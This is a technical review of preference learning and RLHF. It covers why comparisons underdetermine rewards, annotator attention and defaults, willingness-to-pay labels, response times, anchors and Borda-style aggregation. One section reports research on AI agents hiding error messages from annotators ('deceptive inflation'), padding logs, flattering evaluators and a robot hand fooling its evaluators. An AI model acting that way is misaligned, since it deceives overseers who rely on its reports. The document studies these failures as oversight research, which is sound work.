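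A standard reward model scores A 0.85 higher in every row. In the last row, that teaches the AI to give the worse answer. With a million more votes, we could estimate the 0.85 very precisely, but all three explanations would still fit the data.

Xing proves this in general. For any answer scores and attention multipliers, some defaults make the model fit the comparison probabilities exactly. Ruling out defaults helps somewhat, because the majority's choice is then the better answer. The size of its advantage remains unknown, since a small advantage that everybody notices can produce the same majority as a large one that few people notice. Similarly, an even split may mean that the answers are equally good, or that one has a serious flaw nobody spots.

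If attention is the same for every pair and there are no defaults, the usual method works, and the fitted scores are the true ones multiplied by a constant. If attention is uneven, the method can get the order wrong even when the majority picks the better option in every pair. Suppose A, B and C are truly worth 2, 1 and 0. A's merits are hard to see, so only 52.5% of annotators pick it over B, and the same share pick it over C. C's faults are obvious, so 62% pick B over C. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, the best-fitting scores are about 0.27 for A, 0.33 for B and 0 for C. B ranks above A because B beat C by a wider margin, and that margin was wider only because C's faults were easier to see than A's merits.

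The formula is a simplification. Xing motivates it with an economic theory in which people weigh whether paying attention is worth the effort, but derives it from that theory only in a special case. The non-identification result still holds in a more complicated model, as long as the model allows for these three influences.

### When annotators can't see what the AI did

Paying more attention is no help to an annotator who never sees the relevant facts. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study this case, which becomes more common as AI agents do long tasks in the background and people judge a summary or a log. Their annotator sees an observation $O(s)$ of what the AI did, $s$, forms beliefs $B$ about what might have happened, and chooses according to the expected value. With unlimited comparisons, standard training then learns

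$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B\big(s' \mid O(s)\big)\, G(s')$$

where $G$ is the true value of a course of action. In other words, the AI learns to maximise how good its work looks.

In the paper's main example, an assistant installs software and an annotator reads the log. The assistant can add a short command that discards error messages. Suppose a failed installation is worth −3 if the error is visible and −4 if it is hidden, because a hidden error is harder to fix, while not attempting the installation is worth 0. An annotator who finds nothing in the log might think there is a 25% chance of a hidden failure and a 75% chance that the assistant never tried. The annotator would then value the empty log at −1 and prefer it to the visible error at −3. They would prefer the visible error only if they were more than 75% sure that an empty log meant a hidden failure.

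Annotators can also be too suspicious. If they assume that a quiet log means the assistant skipped a step, the assistant learns to print long logs that they would rather not read. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and they call hiding errors deceptive inflation. They prove that, if what happened fully determines what the annotator sees, a policy that looks best but isn't must do at least one of these things compared with the policy that is best. The theorem doesn't require the AI to intend to deceive. Flattery can also win undeserved approval, without hiding anything.

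A natural remedy is to find out what annotators believe and correct for it. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) discusses an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and a ball, and evaluators thought it was holding the ball. A developer who knew of this belief could treat their approval as approval of grasping the ball instead of hovering.

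Comparisons may not fully determine annotators' values even when their beliefs are known perfectly. Lang and colleagues prove that an ambiguity can remain, because adding a constant to the values, or changing them in any way that leaves all the annotator's expectations the same, doesn't affect the comparisons. In the hidden-error example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant discarded errors, so the choices determine only an average of the values of the two cases. An objective that assigns a high value to successes with discarded errors can therefore fit the choices perfectly. In the example with long logs, the ambiguity from unchanged expectations disappears. In four settings with a simulated annotator, standard training never found the best policy. Training that took the annotator's beliefs into account found it in three, though according to the team's own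 theory, one of those successes was luck.

Lang and Forré later made the idea more realistic by assuming that annotators think in terms of features, since nobody forms a probability distribution over everything an AI might have done. Suppose an annotator scores code by its correctness and tidiness, but always assumes that code is as correct as it is tidy. If the score rises by 3 whenever both seem to rise by one unit, the developer learns that the two are worth 3 together, but not how much each is worth. The developer could work that out if the annotator also scored one piece of code that they recognised as correct but messy. More generally, the ambiguity disappears if the annotator's beliefs about different observations vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur. The developer still has to know the features, how far each is present in the AI's actual behaviour, and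 what annotators believe about it. Lang and Forré suggest that a language model's internal representations might substitute for some of this knowledge, but they describe the proposal as preliminary.

The AI can also be ignorant about the person. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) treats the person's beliefs, goals and mood as a hidden state that the AI has to infer from text and clicks. Errors in the AI's model of how that state changes carry over into its estimate of the reward.

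### Economists assume one half to recover the other

Economists who estimate people's preferences from sequences of choices have faced this problem for decades. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares the economists' methods with those of machine learning. The unknowns are what people want, what they think each option will lead to, and how much they discount the future. With ten situations and two options in each, choices supply only ten probabilities, one for each situation, but Rawat and Rust count 211 unknowns.

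One solution is to assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. The economist can then measure what usually follows each option, treat that as what people believed, and focus on inferring what they wanted. Another is to assume that we already know what people want. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that assumed servers want only to win the game. With some restrictions on the form beliefs could take, the researchers could infer from the direction of the serves how likely the players thought each one was to succeed.

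Ordinary reward modelling comes close to assuming rational expectations, because it treats annotators' judgements of the answers as accurate. That assumption is reasonable when they judge something like tone, but much less so when they judge a medical claim. The tennis approach suits factual questions, where a developer can assume that annotators want the correct answer and can then use their wrong choices to infer what they believed.

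Even when people's beliefs are settled, economists need a further restriction to infer rewards from choices, such as assuming they know the reward of one option in every situation. If that assumed reward is wrong, the model fits the observed choices just as well but may mispredict what people will do when circumstances change. Choice data also doesn't show why people's choices vary. Economists usually attribute the variation to passing tastes that only the chooser can see, while a standard model in machine learning assumes that people randomise on purpose. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that, with suitable scaling, the two accounts predict the same behaviour.

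### What each remedy assumes

The easiest remedy is to assume more about how people err. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes models that give annotators a reliability parameter, so that careful people count for more. If each person gets only one number, the model also assumes that they are as reliable about proofs as about poems. Such assumptions can work well where people know what they are choosing, as many travellers presumably do when they pick a route. Rawat and Rust report that a Google Maps system used 110 million trips to infer what travellers want and improved the quality of its routes by 16–24%.

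More comparisons can expose some bad assumptions. If every answer has a single score and nothing else affects choices, the log-odds around any loop (A over B, B over C, C over A) must add up to zero. In the example with uneven attention, they add up to 0.5. Xing looked for loops that don't add up to zero in 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes on 32 language models. These loops accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds. Chance alone would produce about 2.5%, and would rarely produce a difference this large (p = 0.008). This is evidence against a single score for each model, but only weak evidence about attention, because pooling votes from different people and prompts can also create such loops. The test would also miss a uniform taste for concise answers among annotators, because the loops would add up to zero even though the scores were wrong.

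Questions with known answers can measure attention and defaults directly. Suppose 70% of annotators picked A, the longer of two answers, and the developer suspects that they habitually pick long answers. The developer takes pairs of equally good answers, one long and one short, and plants the same error in one answer of each pair. Annotators pick the long answer 88% of the time when the error is in the short one (log-odds of 2) and 27% of the time when it is in the long one (log-odds of −1). The midpoint, 0.5, is the default preference for long answers, and the error moves the log-odds by 1.5 in either direction. A's 70% is a log-odds of 0.85, of which habit accounts for 0.5. The remaining 0.35 reflects a real advantage, a little under a quarter the size of the planted error's effect.

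This calculation assumes that annotators notice the real difference between the answers as readily as planted errors. That is a strong assumption, because developers can most easily plant errors that are easy to check, and possibly nobody knows how to plant the flaws that matter most.

Xing also analysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 comparisons, judging which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the true gaps were known. The effect of a given gap on people's choices varied sixfold between people. Response times added information that the choices lacked. They fell from an average of 2.2 seconds for ties to 1.4 seconds for the largest gap. Xing recommends that annotation platforms record response times. This would help if slow answers also indicate small gaps in annotation, but an annotator who skims past a hidden flaw may answer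 quickly.

The most direct remedy is to inform annotators better, so that they make fewer mistakes. Developers can give them more time, the complete log or tools for checking claims. Lang and colleagues mention combining a few judgements based on full information, which are harder to collect, with many easier ones, and letting annotators question the AI about what it did. These remedies add the assumption that the extra information is accurate and that annotators use it. If an AI supplies the information, we must also assume that the AI is honest.

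More attention can greatly reduce the number of comparisons needed. Suppose A is either better or worse than B by 1 point, there is no default, and the developer wants at most a 5% chance of getting the direction wrong. By Xing's bound, the developer needs at least 4 comparisons when the attention multiplier is 1 and at least 325 when it is 0.1, and no number of comparisons is enough when there is no attention.

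Active querying, in which the system chooses the comparisons it predicts will be most informative, cannot solve this problem, because Xing's limits apply even if each question depends on all the earlier answers. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the most informative comparisons are those where people split about evenly, so an active learner that relies on the model may use its limited queries on pairs where annotators can't see the difference and are guessing.

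Well-chosen questions can still separate explanations that the existing data can't distinguish. In the grocery example, moving the dangerous advice from the long answer to the short one would separate a taste for brevity from a fear of harm. Rawat and Rust cite a more general result, that watching someone in two sufficiently different environments can determine their rewards up to a constant. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer had seen the person in every situation and still could not tell whether they wanted to win or lose. The two results are compatible because the one Rawat and Rust cite takes as given how the person decides.

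## How much do comparisons say about strength of preference?

Suppose one evaluator, perhaps the developer, judges every answer with full attention and complete information and always picks the better one. When training can't make every improvement, the choice of which ones to make still depends on how much each is worth.

A model has limited capacity, and the drift penalty limits how far training can move it from the starting model, so an adjustment that improves some answers can make others worse. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, tracked 100 held-out comparisons during a DPO run. The average loss fell, but 27% of the comparisons had a higher loss than at the start. If training could produce the best answer to every prompt at once, the order of the answers would be enough. Since it has to trade some prompts off against others, it also matters how much better one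 answer is than another.

### The same choices can fit two different best models

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm that sees only which answer won can always find the model the evaluator likes best. Their proof needs two models and two prompts:

1. Model 1 gives the better answer to prompt $x_1$, and Model 2 gives the better answer to prompt $x_2$. Otherwise they behave identically.
2. Imagine two possible evaluators who agree about which answer is better on every prompt. One cares more about $x_1$ and so prefers Model 1 overall. The other cares more about $x_2$ and prefers Model 2.
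3. Each comparison is between answers to the same prompt, so the two evaluators produce identical data, however many comparisons they make.
4. An algorithm given identical data returns the same model, which is the wrong one for at least one of the evaluators.

The paper's illustration uses three prompts. On one, model A corrects a dangerous medical error, which is worth 100 to the evaluator. Model B has better style on the other two, which is worth 0.2 each. B wins two of the three comparisons, but A is better by 99.6 overall. If correcting the error had been worth only 0.1, the comparisons would have had the same results, but B would have been the better model.

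This is a more serious ambiguity than the one about the overall level of each prompt's scores. Suppose the value of a model $\pi$ is the sum over prompts of the expected reward of its answers, which follows from some standard axioms about the evaluator's preferences. Whitfill and Slocum show that two reward functions $r$ and $r'$ then rank all models the same way exactly when

$$r'(x,y) = a\,r(x,y) + b(x), \qquad a > 0$$

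The level $b(x)$ can vary from prompt to prompt, but the unit $a$ has to be the same for all of them. Error-free comparisons don't determine the unit. Multiplying every score on the medical prompt by 1,000 wouldn't change any of the choices, but it might change which model is best.

The theorem covers only comparisons between answers to one prompt. Asking the evaluator to choose between the medical correction and both improvements in style would settle the example. But there are far too many such combinations of improvements to ask about, and comparing whole models is slow. Whitfill and Slocum think an annotator might need weeks to decide which of two chatbots they prefer.

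### What choice frequencies measure

The Bradley–Terry model produces gaps between scores as well as an order, but it infers the gaps from the evaluator's inconsistency. If someone picks A over B 99% of the time, A leads by 4.6 points. If they always picked the better answer, every gap would be infinite. A more reliable evaluator therefore gives the model less information about strength of preference.

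How consistently people choose one answer over another depends on how easily they can tell the two apart, which can have little to do with how much the difference matters. Whitfill and Slocum give the example of two flawed answers, one with an obvious spelling error and one with dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would prefer a corrected version of each, so the Bradley–Terry model treats the two corrections as about equally important. If the danger is harder to spot, the model can even treat the spelling error as the worse fault.

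Large gaps are also hard to measure. Estimating a gap of 1 point with a standard error of half a point takes about 20 repetitions of the same comparison. The same precision takes about 600 repetitions if the gap is 5 and about 88,000 if it is 10, because the evaluator almost never picks the worse answer. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) proves more generally that, when rewards are linear in an answer's features, the error of an estimate based only on choices grows exponentially with the size of the rewards. Whitfill and Slocum note that preference datasets typically contain only one comparison of any given pair, so a reward model's gaps depend heavily on which pairs the network treats as similar.

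Turning choice frequencies into preference strengths requires the right formula, even when the frequencies are accurate. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, consider an evaluator whose chance of picking an answer is its value divided by the sum of the two answers' values. An answer worth 0.9 then beats one worth 0.3 in 75% of comparisons, and an answer worth 0.009 beats one worth 0.003 just as often. The frequencies determine the ratio of the values, but not how much the choice between answers matters on that prompt.

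This evaluator also fits the Bradley–Terry formula perfectly if each score is the logarithm of the answer's value. However many choices we collect between answers to the same prompt, we can't determine from them whether a fitted score is the value itself or its logarithm. Maximising the average value can produce a different model from maximising the average logarithm.

### When one strategy has to serve many prompts

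Zhao and colleagues also work out how much a developer could lose by relying on order alone. They treat a language model as having several strategies from pre-training, such as answering directly or checking each step, and post-training as changing only which strategy the model applies to each prompt. The model cannot tell some prompts apart, so it has to treat those prompts the same way. They assume the best possible comparison data. The algorithm can query the evaluator any number of times about which of any two strategies does better on any prompt, and the evaluator never makes a mistake.

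They then treat this as an election. Each prompt is a voter who ranks the strategies by how well they would answer it. Prompts that look alike to the model form an electoral district, and each district must elect one strategy or a random mixture of several. The voters disagree because different prompts call for different strategies, even though only one person is judging.

Here is an example adapted from the paper, with three maths problems that the model can't tell apart:

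| Strategy | Ordinary problem | Another ordinary problem | Trick question | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Check every step | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| Assume there is a trick | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Checking has the highest total, although it isn't the best strategy for any of the three problems. Earlier work showed that in this situation standard RLHF behaves like a Borda count, a voting rule that gives 2 points for first place and 1 for second. Answering directly gets 4 points, checking gets 3 and assuming a trick gets 2, so the model learns to answer directly. A different voting rule wouldn't solve the problem, because the rankings would have been the same if checking had been worth 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, and answering directly would then have been the right choice.

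The theorem is about the worst case. For any starting model with $m$ strategies and any training algorithm that uses only comparisons, there is some objective for which

$$\frac{\text{value of the best achievable model}}{\text{value of the trained model}} \ \ge\ c\sqrt{m}$$

where $c$ is a constant. This holds when there are far more prompts than strategies or kinds of prompt the model can distinguish, and even if the values of all the strategies on each prompt add up to 1. The ratio on the left is the distortion, a quantity that researchers first studied in elections among people who disagree.

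The reason for the square root is easiest to see when the model can't tell any prompts apart. Take 100 strategies:

1. Divide the prompts into ten equal groups. Prompts in group 1 rank strategy 1 first, prompts in group 2 rank strategy 2 first, and so on. They all rank the remaining strategies in the same order.
2. The algorithm sees these rankings and settles on some mixture of strategies. At least one of the first ten strategies gets a probability of 10% or less. Say it is strategy 7.
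3. Now suppose that on the prompts in group 7, strategy 7 is worth almost 1 and the others almost nothing, while on all other prompts every strategy is worth about 0.01. Tiny differences are enough to keep the rankings as they were.
4. Always using strategy 7 would give an average value of about $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.109$. The trained model gets at most about $0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.019$, which is nearly six times worse.

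With 10,000 strategies in 100 groups, the same calculation gives a factor of about 51. The algorithm fails because the rankings don't show that the choice of strategy hardly matters on 90% of the prompts. For models that can tell some prompts apart, the groups in the full proof are chosen so that each set of prompts they can't tell apart contains a similar mixture of the groups.

The values in the proof are chosen after the algorithm's behavior is known, so the result doesn't mean that ordinary objectives are this bad. We also can't turn the result into a number for a particular chatbot, because nobody knows how to count a real model's strategies. Noise in the evaluator's choices doesn't necessarily help. If the frequencies follow the ratio formula above, and the values on each prompt no longer have to add up to 1, the worst-case factor grows in proportion to $m$ itself.

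Zhao and colleagues think this explains why RLHF has done less for reasoning than for tone or safety. They see backtracking, in which a model stops and reconsiders a step, as a compromise candidate like checking in the table. It has a small downside on every problem but occasionally saves the answer. Most of the backtracking they found in DeepSeek R1, an early reasoning model, served no purpose, but the model can't predict when backtracking will help. They took 50 maths and reasoning questions and found two correct answers to each, one with backtracking and one without. Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a human annotator, chose the answer without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases. It did so both with the instructions written for InstructGPT's annotators and with a one-line instruction to pick the better response.

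This is suggestive, but the annotator was an AI, and it is sensible to prefer the more direct of two correct answers. A real dataset would also contain pairs in which backtracking rescued the answer. The problem arises if such pairs are rare and each counts no more than a pair showing a slight preference for brevity. In mathematics, developers can now avoid this problem by having a program check the result. No such program exists for a research report or a travel plan, the tasks that most concern Zhao and colleagues.

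They also suggest some remedies. Annotators could call a tie unless one answer is much better, though that only suits tasks where success is nearly all or nothing. The developer could tell annotators which behaviours to reward, but only if someone knows what those are. The most promising remedy is to collect a few judgements of preference strength alongside the comparisons. An earlier result in voting theory shows that the worst-case factor then stays below a constant, however many strategies there are, and that the number of judgements needed grows only with the square of the logarithm of $m$.

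### Asking annotators for a price

Whitfill and Slocum collected judgements of strength by asking how much money an improvement would be worth. An annotator saw two answers, ranked them, and entered the most they would be happy to pay to get the better one instead of the worse one. Economists call this willingness to pay. Money has a useful property that a five-point scale lacks, which is that $5 is five times as much as $1, whatever the prompt is about. (Some annotators instead rated each improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1.)

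The resulting dataset, CardinalPrefs, has more than 25,000 judgements by five annotators on pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset. The annotators said informally that entering a sum made each judgement take about 6–10% longer. In one example with a high value, the question was about common data structures, and the worse answer was just the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". In one with a low value, both answers explained what a nuclear family is, and the better one was a bit more formal and informative.

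To train on the sums, Whitfill and Slocum replace the logistic loss with a squared error. If $w$ is the sum for moving from answer $y$ to answer $y'$, the reward model minimises

$$\big(r(x,y') - r(x,y) - w\big)^2$$

over all the judgements. They prove that with enough data this always leads to the evaluator's favourite model, on the assumption that an extra dollar is worth the same to the evaluator however much they have already spent. They also adapt DPO in the same way, and their experiments compare this version with ordinary DPO.

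The most direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for an annotator to say which model they preferred overall. Training on the sums favoured the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, and training on comparisons alone (ordinary DPO) did so in 83.3%. The two methods disagreed in only 48 cases. The annotator liked the model chosen using the sums at least as much as the other in 44 of these, and the model chosen by ordinary DPO at least as much in 16. (The counts overlap because annotators sometimes liked both models equally.) Comparisons alone therefore usually led to the right model, but the sums were much more reliable when the methods disagreed. Whitfill and Slocum had piloted several designs and expanded the one with promising results, which may have exaggerated the difference.

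In a simulation, an existing reward model stood in for the evaluator and supplied exact strengths. Training a language model with 7 billion parameters on those strengths gave an average reward 50% higher than training on the order alone, and it was ahead after 2,000 steps of where ordinary DPO ended up after 14,000. Human judgements of strength are much noisier than these. The last experiment trained the same language model on the real CardinalPrefs data:

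| Measure | Comparisons alone | With stated sums |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks the preferred answer higher | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, with pairs weighted by the stated sum | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, with pairs weighted by importance, as judged by an AI | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| The same, only for differences of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| The same, only for differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

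The theory predicts this pattern. Both versions get about the same number of pairs right, but the version with sums gets more of the important pairs right and does worse on style. This is a good trade if the sums are accurate.

The absolute scores are less encouraging. An accuracy of 51% is barely better than a coin toss, so neither version had learned much about which answers the annotators preferred. The results also depend heavily on the strength of the drift penalty. With a weaker penalty the accuracies were 50% and 65%, and with a stronger one both were 34%. Whitfill and Slocum report no significance tests for this experiment. The Arena-Hard scores are too low to show much about how the method would work on a model people would use.

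The sums themselves are also open to doubt, because nobody had to pay them. Whitfill and Slocum cite experimental economics for the view that real and hypothetical payments usually give fairly similar results, but most of that research concerns goods that people might buy for themselves. These five annotators, like most, had no use for the answers they were valuing. Anyone who knows that larger sums count for more also has a reason to inflate them.

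The theorem is about one evaluator, but the data come from five people. Whitfill and Slocum divided each annotator's sums by their standard deviation, which assumes that the improvements each annotator saw varied about equally in importance. In a small check, the annotators' judgements matched only about 67% of the time. The model trained on sums had 56% lower squared error on held-out sums than one trained on comparisons, so the sums are more than noise. However, we would expect a model trained to predict the sums to be better at predicting them.

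### Graded labels

The graded scales on some annotation screens also record strength, but to use them in training, developers have to assign numbers to labels such as "slightly better" and "significantly better". For its Llama 2 models, Meta tried hand-picked margins, requiring the chosen answer to lead by an extra 3 points for the strongest label and by 2, 1 and 0 for the weaker ones. The HelpSteer2 project instead multiplied the loss by 3, 2 or 1, also picked by hand.

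Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, learn the numbers from the data. They assume that an annotator senses the gap in quality between two answers and picks a label according to which cut-offs that gap passes, with some random variation. Training adjusts the cut-offs and the reward model together. On 448 held-out comparisons, the model predicted exactly which of seven labels the annotator chose in 30% of cases and came within one level in 73%. When they instead fitted the cut-offs to a finished reward model, those figures were at most 16% and 49%.

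The graded labels also improved predictions of which answer was better. The model trained on them made 282 errors on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, compared with 433 for a plain Bradley–Terry model. When it was wrong, it scored the worse answer higher by an average of 0.5 points, compared with 3.8 for the Bradley–Terry model. Part of this drop may only reflect a smaller scale, since training penalizes large cut-offs. The advantage over the hand-picked numbers was less consistent. The best version of the method had the highest average on RewardBench in three of six combinations of dataset and language model.

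Learned cut-offs still don't guarantee a common unit across prompts. An annotator might call one limerick "significantly better" than another and use the same label for advice that avoids a trip to hospital. Training would then push the model toward similar score gaps for both pairs.

### Response times

Response times cost almost nothing to record. Psychologists often explain them with a drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until the total in favour of one option reaches a threshold. The stronger the preference, the faster the evidence builds up. If $\Delta$ is the gap in value between A and B, and $a$ is the amount of evidence the person requires, then the chance of picking A and the average decision time are

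$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2a\Delta}}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{a\tanh(a\Delta)}{\Delta}$$

Taken alone, the choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. With $a = 1$, a person picks the better answer 99.8% of the time if the gap is 3 and over 99.99% of the time if it is 6. The choices hardly change, but the average decision time halves, from a third to a sixth of what it would be for two equally good answers. Sawarni and colleagues use this to prove that, with response times, the error of their estimate grows only polynomially with the size of the rewards. They tested their method on synthetic data and on choices between images, which take a fairly constant time to view, whereas reading time depends on the text.

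Response times can also replace some of the assumptions about noise. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer showed in *Time will tell* (2021) that choices reveal preferences without any assumption about the noise distribution, as long as the response times meet a simple condition. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) assumes a drift-diffusion model and proves that a system can adapt to an unfamiliar person's rewards from a few examples of choices with response times, but not always from choices alone.

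Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, make a weaker assumption. They suppose only that faster choices tend to indicate stronger preferences within a group of similar comparisons, such as those by one annotator on texts of similar length. Their method sorts the comparisons in each group from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to put the gaps in the same order. For two comparisons, where $s_1$ is the gap for the faster choice and $s_2$ the gap for the slower one, training maximises

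$$\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}+1} \times \frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_2}+1}$$

The 1 in each denominator stands for an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero, which is always ranked last. Ranking it last pushes both real gaps above zero, so the chosen answers score higher than the rejected ones. With only one comparison in a group, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

In simulations, ResponseRank was as accurate as the Bradley–Terry model with only 61–83% as much data. But real response times did not help on MultiPref, a dataset of text comparisons by 227 crowdworkers. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that this is because the annotators also had to rate several qualities and justify their choices, so the recorded times covered much more than the decision. Annotators' own statements that a preference was slight or clear added 0.6 percentage points on RewardBench 2, which was not statistically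 significant. Agreement among the four annotators who judged each pair helped most, adding 3.0 points. But agreement is also a kind of choice frequency, so it would be about as high for a spelling error as for dangerous advice.

Response times could be misleading in Whitfill and Slocum's example. An evaluator can reject a misspelt answer in a second, while finding a wrong dose might take a minute of careful reading. Under the drift-diffusion model, the spelling error would then count as the more important difference. Response times measure how quickly a difference becomes clear, so they are evidence of importance only where more important differences are also quicker to spot.

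### Fixed reference points

Comparisons only relate answers to one another, so they leave the unit of each prompt's scores open. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, also relate every answer to the same two quality thresholds, which they call anchors. Besides the comparisons, each answer gets one label for whether it reaches the low threshold and another for whether it reaches the high one.

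Their reward model gives each answer an average quality $r$ and a standard deviation $s$, which shows how much judgements of the answer vary. (They mainly have disagreement between annotators in mind, but $s$ could equally describe one evaluator who judges differently on different days.) Comparisons alone can't determine these numbers. Doubling every $r$ and every $s$ leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged, and one could do this for a single prompt without touching the others. If the bars are at $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, and an answer reaches them with probabilities $q_1$ and $q_2$, then

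$$s = \frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s\,z_1$$

where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the points at which the standard normal distribution function equals $q_1$ and $q_2$. Put the bars at 0 and 1, and suppose one answer reaches the low bar 69% of the time and the high bar 31% of the time. Its average quality is 0.5 and its standard deviation is 1. Another answer reaches the low bar 98% of the time and the high bar only 2% of the time. It has the same average quality, but a standard deviation of about 0.25.

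In the experiments, a reward model trained with anchors on MultiPref scored between 78% and 82% on RewardBench, depending on where the anchor labels came from. Bradley–Terry models scored 72% or 76%, depending on whether they used the share of votes or only the majority's choice. A model with variances but no anchors scored 73%, so the anchor labels seem to matter more than the flexibility added by the variances. Halving the number of anchor labels made little difference. But on a second benchmark, a Bradley–Terry model trained on MultiPref did slightly better than the models with anchors.

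All the anchor labels in these results came from an existing reward model or from DeepSeek models acting as judges, not from people, and the bars were set at fixed percentiles of their scores. Some of the improvement may therefore come from copying a stronger model's opinions, and we don't yet know whether quick human labels would work as well. AI judges also have trouble with strength of preference. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) points out that a language model can rank options consistently and still give dollar values that don't add up. If A is worth $3 more than B, and B is worth $2 more than C, then A should be worth $5 more than C. Developers could run the same check on the dollar values that human annotators give.

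Anchors supply a common scale of quality, but whether this solves the problem of the medical error depends on how the developer defines the bars. If the low bar is "acceptable for this kind of request", a clumsy limerick and a dangerous dose both fall below it. If the bar is "unlikely to cause serious harm", only the dose does. Fang and colleagues prove that two bars are enough to determine the scale, but the developer still has to decide what the scale measures.

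## What is lost when many people's comparisons are pooled?

The last section considered a single evaluator. Real preference data comes from dozens or thousands of annotators, who disagree partly because they make mistakes and partly because they want different things. A reward model still gives each answer one score, so training has to resolve these disagreements. Developers seldom choose the rule for resolving them, because the loss function determines it.

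### The voting rule inside the loss function

Suppose 100 annotators compare every pair of three answers to a prompt. Fifty-five rank them A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 45 rank them B, C, A. A majority of 55 to 45 therefore prefers A to each of the other answers, and everyone prefers B to C. Yet the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores rank B first, with about 1.5 for B, 1.0 for A and 0 for C.

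B comes out on top because it has the highest Borda score, which is the chance that a random annotator prefers an answer to a randomly drawn rival. B wins 45% of the time against A and 100% against C, an average of 72.5%. A averages 55% and C 22.5%. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that Bradley–Terry learning always ranks answers this way, provided that the data are unlimited and each answer can take any score. Let $P(y \succ z)$ be the share of people who prefer $y$ to $z$, and draw the compared answers independently from a distribution $D$ (an answer drawn against itself counts as a tie). Then

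$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[P(y \succ z)\big]$$

1. At the best fit, nudging the score of any answer $y$ no longer reduces the loss. Setting that derivative to zero gives $\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\sigma(r(y) - r(z))\big] = \text{Borda}(y)$. The left side is the win rate that the model predicts for $y$ against a random rival, so the prediction is right on average, even if it is wrong for every single pair.
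2. Let $f(t) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\sigma(t - r(z))\big]$, the predicted win rate of an answer with score $t$. This function is the same for all answers, and it rises with $t$.
3. Since $\text{Borda}(y) = f(r(y))$, an answer with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward.

The identity in the first step goes back to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on scoring tournaments. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that DPO also follows the Borda count.

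The Borda rule favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others can't stand. In the example, nobody ranks B last, while 45 annotators rank A last. Many people would call B a sensible compromise, though critics usually complain that Borda rewards blandness. With a weak drift penalty, training can make the model write B almost every time, although 55% of the annotators preferred A.

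A drawback is that the result depends on which rival answers are in the data. Language models tend to write the same answer in many slightly different wordings. If the data contain nine wordings of A instead of one, most of B's comparisons are against A, and B narrowly loses those. B's average falls to 50.5%, A's is 51%, and A ranks first, although nobody's preferences have changed. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix that gives less weight to answers with many near-duplicates. The developer then has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as duplicates.

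Real reward models can't set each answer's score independently, since one network has to score them all. This can break even the guarantee that an answer everyone prefers to another will score higher. For instance, if a reward model scored answers only by length and short answers won most comparisons, it would learn to score short answers higher, even in the one pair where everyone preferred the long answer. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem that such failures can occur with the Bradley–Terry loss and a broad family of other losses whenever the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features.

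### Pooled votes and total welfare

B is a good compromise only if the 55 who preferred A didn't lose much by it, and the votes don't show how much they lost. The problem already arises with two answers. Suppose 60% of people prefer A, and everyone always picks the answer that is better for them. If each supporter gains 0.1 from getting A instead of B and each opponent loses 0.9, A lowers average welfare:

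$$0.6 \times 0.1 - 0.4 \times 0.9 = -0.30$$

If the gap is 0.5 for everyone, A raises average welfare by $0.6 \times 0.5 - 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.10$. The comparisons split 60–40 in both cases, and collecting a million more would not change that split.

A similar problem arose with a single evaluator when one prompt had to be traded off against another. With many evaluators, the gains and losses also fall on different people, so the sums above already assume that one person's gains and losses can be compared with another's.

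Inconsistent choosers give more away. Suppose person $i$ values answers between 0 and 1 and follows a personal Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(i \text{ picks } A) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(u_i(A) - u_i(B))\big)$$

Here $\beta$ measures reliability, as in Boltzmann rationality, not the strength of the drift penalty. Someone who picks the best possible answer over the worst 99% of the time has a $\beta$ of about 4.6. In the first case, supporters with only 0.1 at stake now pick A 61% of the time and opponents pick it 2% of the time, so A gets 37% of the votes and loses. In the second, A gets 58% and wins. The better answer now wins in both cases, because people with little at stake choose almost at random and their votes partly cancel out.

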